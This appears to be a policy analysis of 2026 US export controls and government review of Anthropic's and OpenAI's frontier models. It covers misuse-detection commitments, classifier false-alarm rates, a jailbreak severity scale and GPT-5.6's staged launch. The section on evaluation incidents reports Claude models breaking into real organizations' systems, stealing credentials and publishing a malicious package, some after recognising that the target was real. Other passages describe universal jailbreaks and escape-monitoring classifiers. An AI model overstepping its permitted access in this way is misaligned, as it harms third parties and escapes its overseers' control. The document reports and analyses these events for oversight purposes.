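A company can still sue on the ground that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers Congress gave it, but *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company that it accused of using forced labor. The company argued that the 2018 act did not let Commerce blacklist it for human rights abuses, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the restriction.

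Under the court's test, a challenger must show that:

- Congress ruled out court review only by implication, not expressly;
- no other procedure exists for reviewing the claim;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

An ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough for such a claim to succeed. The court repeated an earlier description of this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and it gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

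This standard weakens several of the best arguments against the June 12 order. Harvard Law Review relied heavily on BIS's own regulations, which suggest that answering a prompt does not "release" a model. But the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. Critics also cited the House bill on remote access as a sign that BIS lacked the power it claimed. The judges rejected the textile company's similar argument about a pending bill because an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command. They relied on a broad provision that lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. Commerce could cite that provision again.

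The best remaining statutory argument may be the one four House members raised in June, which relies on the act's requirement to consult other agencies and notify the public before identifying an emerging technology for control. Commerce could reply that the same section allows interim controls.

An American company is unlikely to get much easier treatment. Eleven days before the textile ruling, the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected a challenge by FedEx under the same act. The court let Commerce hold FedEx strictly liable for aiding other people's export violations, so Commerce does not have to prove that FedEx knew about them. In any such case, the government may also show classified evidence to the judge but not to the company.

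Constitutional claims have better prospects. Lawfare noted, in discussing a different statute, that they can survive even broad limits on court review. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Anthropic is still fighting another designation under a separate law. The August ruling does not decide any question about export controls, but a company that could prove the government was punishing it for its views might have a similar claim.

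Timing is another obstacle to challenging the controls in court. Lutnick withdrew them a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left the company with nothing to sue over. The government can end a case by lifting the restriction and still keep the power to impose a new one.

### What the June 30 clause leaves open

Lutnick did not say what would count as a change of circumstances, how serious a breach must be, who decides whether one has occurred, or whether Anthropic would get time to correct it. Anthropic's promises cover future models, but the clause refers only to "a license requirement" and does not name the models that a new requirement would cover. If the company and officials disagreed over a future model, officials might respond by restricting Fable 5. The clause also has no expiry date.

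Customers have no protection either. Spencer Fane advised companies to write protections into their contracts, such as a requirement that an AI supplier tell them promptly about any threatened export control. The firm noted that contracts usually cover brief outages, which earn a credit, and long ones, which allow the customer to cancel, but an 18-day shutdown falls between the two.

### Other ways the arrangement could end

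Anthropic could stop cooperating, since its commitments are voluntary. But withdrawing would break them, so it would be riskier for Anthropic than for a developer with an ordinary testing agreement.

A president could rescind Executive Order 14409, as Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. That would remove the order's basis for the 30-day review and the NSA's threshold. It would not automatically cancel Anthropic's promises to Commerce, and it would not change BIS's powers, because those come from an act of Congress and its regulations.

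Commerce could also change its policy without a new order from the president. It could stop asking Anthropic for anything, or replace private letters with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that "is informed" letters often precede broader public restrictions. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and list them in a holding category of its control list. Every developer would then know which models concerned the government. But a published control would restrict all models with those features, including ones that had caused no trouble.

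Congress could confirm Commerce's authority or limit it. The House's remote access bill would remove much of the doubt about that authority. Rozenshtein wants a law that sets meaningful standards and a defined process for deciding when the government may restrict a model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argued that the June order strengthened the case for legislation. Such a law could still let the government block a dangerous model but require it to explain why.

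### Reserve power or unwritten license

The argument for an open-ended reservation is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might become dangerous. Testers may discover new abilities months after release, and attackers keep inventing jailbreaks. If Commerce had promised to act only on a fixed list of triggers, it might be unable to respond to a danger that wasn't listed. A published list could also show foreign intelligence services which activities would attract attention. Kessler made a broader version of this case in July, when he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

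Critics reply that the clause turns a voluntary arrangement into a license. Anthropic may sell its models only while Commerce is satisfied, and Commerce has not published any criteria. Spencer Fane called the voluntary framework "coercive in practice" because a developer that declines to cooperate now has to consider an order backed by criminal penalties. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

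The comparison with a license is inexact, because the June 30 letter did not require Anthropic to get permission before launching its next model. But Anthropic is in one respect worse off than an ordinary license holder, who can usually cite written terms. Anthropic's general promises are public, but the specific terms are not.

The need for flexibility justifies part of the clause. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) agrees with Anthropic that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. If he is right, people will keep finding new jailbreaks, and Commerce will nearly always be able to cite a change of circumstances, so requiring one would barely limit its power. Commerce could keep its emergency power and still promise written reasons, a short period for repairs when the danger allows, and a prompt review after any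 shutdown. None of these commitments would reveal secrets or require officials to predict the next threat.

### What has happened since July

By early December 2026 there was no public report that Commerce had reimposed controls on Anthropic's models or sent a similar letter to another AI developer. But officials had extended the threat to the whole industry. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path laid out in Trump's executive order, although the order describes that path as voluntary.

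Relations with Anthropic improved. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick told Axios on September 1. "They've done what we asked." The remark would make it awkward for Commerce to claim that the company had broken its commitments that summer, but it doesn't limit what the department may do if circumstances change. Axios credited Brown with repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Because the goodwill depends so much on a few people, it may not last if one of them leaves.

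In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to computing power, but not to AI models. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. BIS published the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the license requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to decide whether using a model over the internet is an export.

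"Is informed" letters are private, so a narrow one, such as a letter about a single foreign customer, might have gone unnoticed, but another shutdown of a widely used model would have been hard to miss.

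## What Anthropic agreed to detect, report and share

Howard Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three short promises by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane summarizes. Anthropic's announcement of the same day lists four longer ones, with details about testing, staff and computing power. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company fails to keep "its commitments", but it is not publicly known whether that phrase covers only Lutnick's list or both.

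### Where the two lists differ

| Lutnick's letter | Closest published commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing | The letter covers more kinds of risk; Anthropic adds outside tests of its repairs |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early access to some models and their safeguards; a shared voluntary standard for the industry | The letter covers all releases; Anthropic says what testers would get |
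| Inform the government of malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns | The letter sets no threshold; Anthropic includes jailbreaks that no criminal has used |
| No equivalent | Joint research, with dedicated teams and a significant compute allocation | Only Anthropic lists it |

The first promise, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, is to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". "Proactively" implies that Anthropic must look for problems before anyone reports them. Neither list specifies how hard it must look or how quickly it must fix what it finds. Anthropic did say it would immediately start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, for example if attackers were using one to cripple power grids or banks.

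Anthropic offered the government early access only to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic would presumably judge this first, since nobody else knows what an unfinished model can do. It promised access to the safeguards as well as the model, and said its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers. But it promised this access before "broad release", while the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are counted back from the release to trusted partners. Anthropic could therefore keep its published commitment and still let partners use a model before the government had tested it.

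Lutnick's version of the promise to report is broader because it has no qualifier like "significant". Anthropic went further than that version in other ways, offering to show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them and to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order created.

Neither list gives a deadline in hours or days, and Anthropic names the recipients only as "appropriate government counterparts". Neither includes a promise to postpone a launch or withdraw a model if testers find something serious, even though Anthropic and the administration had fought over this on June 12. Anthropic also acknowledged that its four commitments combine new proposals with work it was already doing, so it conceded less than the list suggests.

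### How Anthropic looks for misuse

To keep the first and third promises, Anthropic has to detect misuse among a very large number of ordinary conversations. It uses several layers of defense because it assumes each will sometimes fail.

The first safeguard is training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety classifiers then check the request and the answer. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic later analyzes usage for patterns of misuse, which can reveal an attacker who has split a task into harmless-looking pieces.

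In a second post, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered on July 3, Anthropic set out four categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing attack code, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block for now |
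| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The second category is the most difficult. A company may hire specialists to attack its own network, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. The requests differ in who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks both kinds of request until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. With Mythos 5, it vetted the users instead.

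Fable 5 blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and most of these fall in the third category. A minor jailbreak unlocks only tasks within this margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behavior beyond it.

On June 30 Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. The program runs on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

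Some business customers do not want Anthropic to keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Automated monitoring can flag an attack as it happens, but if nobody keeps the conversation, investigators who learn of an attack months later will have less data to analyze, and Anthropic will have less to give the government.

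### What the 99% figure means

Anthropic's June classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one known technique, not to the variations that attackers usually try after being blocked. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account would give Anthropic good reason to investigate it. The layers together therefore work better than one would expect from the classifier's figure alone.

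Anthropic said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported the increase without a figure. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged gets an answer from a weaker model. The delay could matter more to a security team trying to repair a flaw before criminals find it.

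CAISI's favorable verdict on the safeguards is hard to evaluate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", so it is unclear whether CAISI chose those words or accepted Anthropic's. Neither organization has published how many people tested the safeguards, how long they spent or which attacks they tried. Because the verdict covered the safeguards before and after the repair, it does not show how much the new classifier improved the product.

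Better public evidence came from FAR.AI, a safety research organization that measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so the comparison supports Anthropic's claim that its protection was unusually good, but it doesn't show that the protection is unbreakable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards also held in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks.

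### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day and that 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are truly harmful. The numbers here are invented, since Anthropic does not publish its own. The table shows three possible settings of the safety margin:

| Invented setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are truly harmful | Harmful requests missed |
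|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 100 |
| Wide margin (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 99,990 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Very wide margin (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5%) | 999 | 499,950 | 0.2% | 1 |

The fourth column shows the share of flagged requests that are harmful. With the wide margin, that is 990 / (990 + 99,990). The classifier is right about 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, yet about 99 of every 100 flags point to an innocent user, because there are almost 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

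Given these numbers, Anthropic could not apply Lutnick's third promise literally. If "malicious activity" meant any malicious activity, Anthropic could forward every flag, but officials would then receive about 101,000 reports a day, nearly all of them about people fixing their own code. If staff spent five minutes checking each flag first, the work would take about 8,400 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Either way, Anthropic could not report the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed.

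The 990 real cases would also vary in importance. A teenager asking for a program to knock a friend's game server offline has malicious intent, but the government gains little from hearing about it. It would gain more from hearing about a group probing the control systems of several power companies, even if each of the group's requests looked less alarming than the teenager's.

A workable duty to report misuse therefore needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines what officials learn. A threshold based on confidence would require a report once a human reviewer had confirmed the misuse. One based on harm would cover attacks on critical infrastructure or signs of a foreign intelligence service. A third could be based on the number of related accounts, because coordinated activity suggests an organized attacker. Anthropic's word "significant" could cover all three, but the company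 can interpret it as it likes. The public has not seen any threshold it uses with the government.

### The jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic also proposed a common way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. In June, the company and the administration had looked at the same report and disagreed completely about how dangerous its findings were, and they had no accepted measure to settle the disagreement.

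The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic meant each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
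- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published one gets the full score, while one that took a specialist months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which judgment can raise but not lower. Anthropic might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if developers had no quick way to stop the jailbreak. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the process ends and it gets CJS-0.

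That last rule decides the June case. Weaker models matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's retest, and on that evidence the capability gain is zero:

| Criterion | Amazon's June finding | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models gave the same results | Maximum: attack code that speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Maximum: works on every kind of target tried |
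| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Maximum: one prompt, first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Maximum: posted on a public forum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

An official who distrusted Anthropic's comparison might give the June finding one point for capability gain, and the other criteria would then count. The finding would get some credit for breadth because the technique had worked on several vulnerabilities, but it would score low on discoverability because Amazon had reported it privately. It would probably still rate near the bottom of the scale.

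The imagined jailbreak would be harder to classify if a trusted researcher had found it after months of work and told only Anthropic. Its discoverability would fall to zero, which might lower the provisional level even though the model's weakness was just as serious. The assessor could then raise the level, and cases like this are a good reason to allow that discretion.

#### A scale that takes a side

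Anthropic's scale measures only how much capability a particular jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, which reflects the company's own position in the June dispute. Officials had worried about what a Mythos-class model could do. The scale is a reasonable way to decide which repair to make first, but it is less suited to deciding whether a model should be on the market at all, because a minor jailbreak can be the first sign that an attacker will soon find a major one.

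The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high for capability gain, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

That makes sense for an old vulnerability, but comparing a jailbreak with what rival AI models can do means that jailbreaks score lower as the industry's safeguards get worse. If two rivals have safeguards that can be broken for less than $300, their abilities are in effect already available to criminals, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less. A government could correct for this by also tracking what attackers can get from any model in absolute terms.

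#### From Anthropic's draft to an industry proposal

The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looked for lessons in two decades of such systems. A software flaw usually behaves the same way each time, but an AI model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Two assessors could therefore give the same jailbreak different scores for ease of use unless they agreed on how many attempts to make.

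Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. On July 23 Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, called for safety standards across the industry, according to *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include those four companies, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

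The criteria are so close to Anthropic's that the Forum's system appears to be the successor to the July draft. If so, this is the clearest progress on the fourth published commitment, a common industry standard. By early December, no US agency was publicly known to have adopted either version. Anthropic's draft also does not link any severity level to a deadline for telling the government. If it required notice of a CJS-3 jailbreak within a day, for example, outsiders could check whether the promise of "rapid" sharing was kept.

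### How the promises held up after July

The first serious test came within a month and involved accidents during model evaluations, with no malicious user. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

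The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, noted that each model took a different approach to hacking:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning recognized that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
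- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

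These incidents show a weakness in how Anthropic kept its first promise. Mythos 5 was one of the two models in Lutnick's letter, and "proactively" detecting risks would seem to include noticing that the model had attacked an outside party. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. It had reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, after the fact. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the incidents either.

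Anthropic moved quickly once it looked. It stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23, identified the three incidents by the next day, contacted Irregular and the victims on July 27, and published an account on July 30. Anthropic gave these dates but did not say whether or when it had told the US government.

#### A gap in the duty to report

It is doubtful that Anthropic had promised to tell the government about the incidents. The third promise on Lutnick's list concerns "malicious activity", and no person had acted maliciously. Anthropic's own commitment covers jailbreaks and misuse patterns, but nobody had jailbroken or misused the models. The incidents fit the first promise on Lutnick's list, which requires the company to address security risks but does not expressly require it to report them. Both lists date from a dispute about people attacking a model's safeguards, and they apply poorly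 to damage caused by the model itself.

On October 9, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration was taking a more active role after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. The disclosure shows that Anthropic's voluntary promise had some effect, but the White House evidently no longer considered such promises sufficient, only 14 weeks after Lutnick had accepted them.

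#### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out about seven months earlier, in January 2026.

Anthropic then searched far more widely. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Because serious incidents are so rare, almost none of the flags led to one. A second automated stage can make reviewing that many flags manageable, but Claude may have blind spots about its own behavior.

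False alarms can also tire reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate system that checks training environments for flaws. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed its correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic did better at addressing the risks it had found, which was the second half of the first promise. It built a classifier that monitors a model during tests for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation and paused some training for several weeks.

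Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, tests should run without internet access. Before starting, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that each challenge has a solution, because a model stuck on an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a false statement that the model had no access helped cause the July incidents. During the test, a monitor should stop any run that goes outside its permitted scope.

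As worded, this request would include government testers. UK AISI had reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the rules address a real danger. But they also let the company under review set conditions for its reviewers. Preparing to meet those conditions takes extra time, which matters if a government has only 30 days with a model.

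#### Later Claude models

Anthropic later launched Fable 5.1 with new security and privacy safeguards. ITPro also mentions that the company reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, the first time the institute had no part in testing a new Anthropic model in advance. Lutnick's letter did not require Commerce's approval for either launch, and Commerce is not publicly known to have given it.

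The second promise, on protocols and standards, may have changed how Anthropic launches its models. Outsiders can hardly check, because the White House's testing framework and Anthropic's specific terms with Commerce remain unpublished.

### Should the developer be the judge?

Anthropic decides which models are important enough for early access, which jailbreaks are significant and how severe each one is. It also ran the comparison that found Amazon's results harmless. This gives it a conflict of interest, because it would lose money by deciding against itself. David Sacks made this complaint in June, accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

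*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, extends the criticism to the whole industry. It compares AI companies with weapons makers, which have Pentagon inspectors stationed in their factories, and objects that outside researchers usually see an AI company's work only after something has gone wrong. It calls for the government to set hazard levels and for independent examiners to work inside the companies.

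The best reply is that only Anthropic can do the detecting, because attackers use Claude through its servers and nobody else sees what they ask. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* recounts how the company noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 that turned out to be an espionage campaign by attackers believed to have links to China. A government tester examining the model before launch could not have found that campaign. To detect the next one itself, the government would need continuous access to the private conversations of millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

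This justifies leaving detection to Anthropic, but not all the judgments. Someone else could set the threshold for reports, score a jailbreak from a written description or examine a sample of the alarms Anthropic dismissed. The fourth incident is good evidence for such checks, because Anthropic discovered its mistake while gathering records for an outside reviewer.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, and ITPro reports that it has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialists will monitor its development practices from inside. These arrangements bring in people with less at stake, though Anthropic agreed to both and could presumably end them. CAISI's staff could also test Anthropic's promise to report, without reading any customer's conversations, by sending known attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many Anthropic reports to the government.

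## The limited release of GPT-5.6 and later launches

In the first week of June 2026, just before Anthropic launched Fable 5, OpenAI said it would comply with Trump's new executive order and let the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). CAISI already had early access to OpenAI's models under the 2024 agreement, so OpenAI was mainly promising to join a procedure that officials had not yet written. Three weeks later, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

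### Who made the request and who chose the customers

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. By late June OpenAI had been previewing them to the government for about a month, including at chief executive Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected to start with only about 20 companies, or to need government approval for each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

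The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office, a source told Axios. On Wednesday, June 24, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives a blunter account, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Both accounts come from unnamed sources.

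The limited preview began on Friday, June 26. OpenAI announced the upcoming public launch late on July 7 and released all three models on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff to expect a gap of a "couple of weeks".

Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. When the preview ended, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release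 a model.

The official was right about the law, but the memo is probably the more reliable account of what happened, because Altman was explaining to his own employees why most customers would have to wait. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of company the government approved or whether it rejected any.

### What the testers found

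CAISI ran the American tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. In an interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), Altman said that when the testers reported a problem, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behavior was good.

The public has not seen CAISI's findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on the day of the public launch, contains no results from CAISI. The table of contents for the previous model's card, GPT-5.5, lists a section on CAISI's biology tests. Officials had told CAISI in June to pause its own public reports, which may explain the omission.

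The card describes UK AISI's findings. In one test, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulation.

Other testers saw smaller gains. Irregular, a security company, asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and devices. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, compared with 11 of 205 for GPT-5.5. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Sol with OpenAI's filters for biological risks switched off and found that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience.

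In its most worrying results, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. The testers had help that criminals would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and a live view of the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones and did not believe the safeguards would hold against experts.

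### What changed before the public launch

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The system card explains how the safeguards work but does not attribute any change to CAISI.

Sol and Terra have a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the activity suggests that the answer will be harmful, the system pauses the answer while a second AI model checks it. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue. According to OpenAI, Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safeguards also block some legitimate work, so users can resend a blocked request to a less capable model.

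OpenAI's June 26 announcement already described a system that pauses answers for review, so this safeguard existed before the preview. Officials could have suggested it in early June, or OpenAI could have planned it all along.

At least some improvements came from OpenAI's own testing. The company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip running automated attacks. With the blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83% of a set of hacking tasks. With the early safeguards on, the model solved 10%, and after further repairs it solved none. Four private testing organizations had also been attacking the safeguards since June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

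The evidence that the American review made GPT-5.6 safer is therefore mostly Altman's own account. He praised the officials' technical skill, but he would also need their goodwill for his next launch. His account is plausible, since UK AISI's findings led to fixes in the same way, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Why OpenAI agreed to a request it could refuse

Altman told staff that a limited preview was the fastest way to a wide release. OpenAI gave the same reason publicly and added that it was helping the administration develop a "repeatable process" for future launches. It also said it wanted stronger safeguards and a phased release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

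Fear of export controls probably mattered a great deal, though none of these statements mentions it. When Altman spoke to Lutnick on June 24, Lutnick had imposed a license requirement on Anthropic only 12 days earlier, and both of Anthropic's new models were still offline. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter without notice. If Lutnick did warn Altman against releasing the model without approval, Altman would probably have understood that risk even if Lutnick didn't mention Anthropic.

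OpenAI also had less to lose by agreeing. By waiting, it lost about two weeks of sales of a new product while its older models stayed on the market. If it had refused and then received an export order, it might have had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear cannot fully explain why OpenAI cooperated. It would probably have accepted some review anyway. What happened to Anthropic better explains why OpenAI accepted stricter terms than it had expected. Tech Brew described AI companies in this position as "voluntold".

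Some reports suggested another motive, that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Altman told CNBC that these reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" and that he saw no connection between the government owning shares and the right approach to regulation.

### The government's reasons for staged access

Officials gave few reasons in public. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that companies with such models had adequate safeguards. The White House was still writing its testing framework, so it had no settled procedure to apply. Roytburg and Nolan describe the aim as keeping advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

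The comparison with Mythos was only partly accurate. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of writing attack code and produced about a third as much text. But in tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of risk on its internal scale. Based on the preview's system card, the commentator thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6* that the model was much better than GPT-5.5 but not as good as Mythos.

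UK AISI's results are a stronger reason for delay than the comparison with Mythos. Sol could attack weakly defended networks, and experts could get past its safeguards within hours. A short period with few users gave OpenAI time to repair the safeguards before criminals could try them. It also let the company learn how often the new filters interfered with ordinary work, which OpenAI named as one purpose of the preview.

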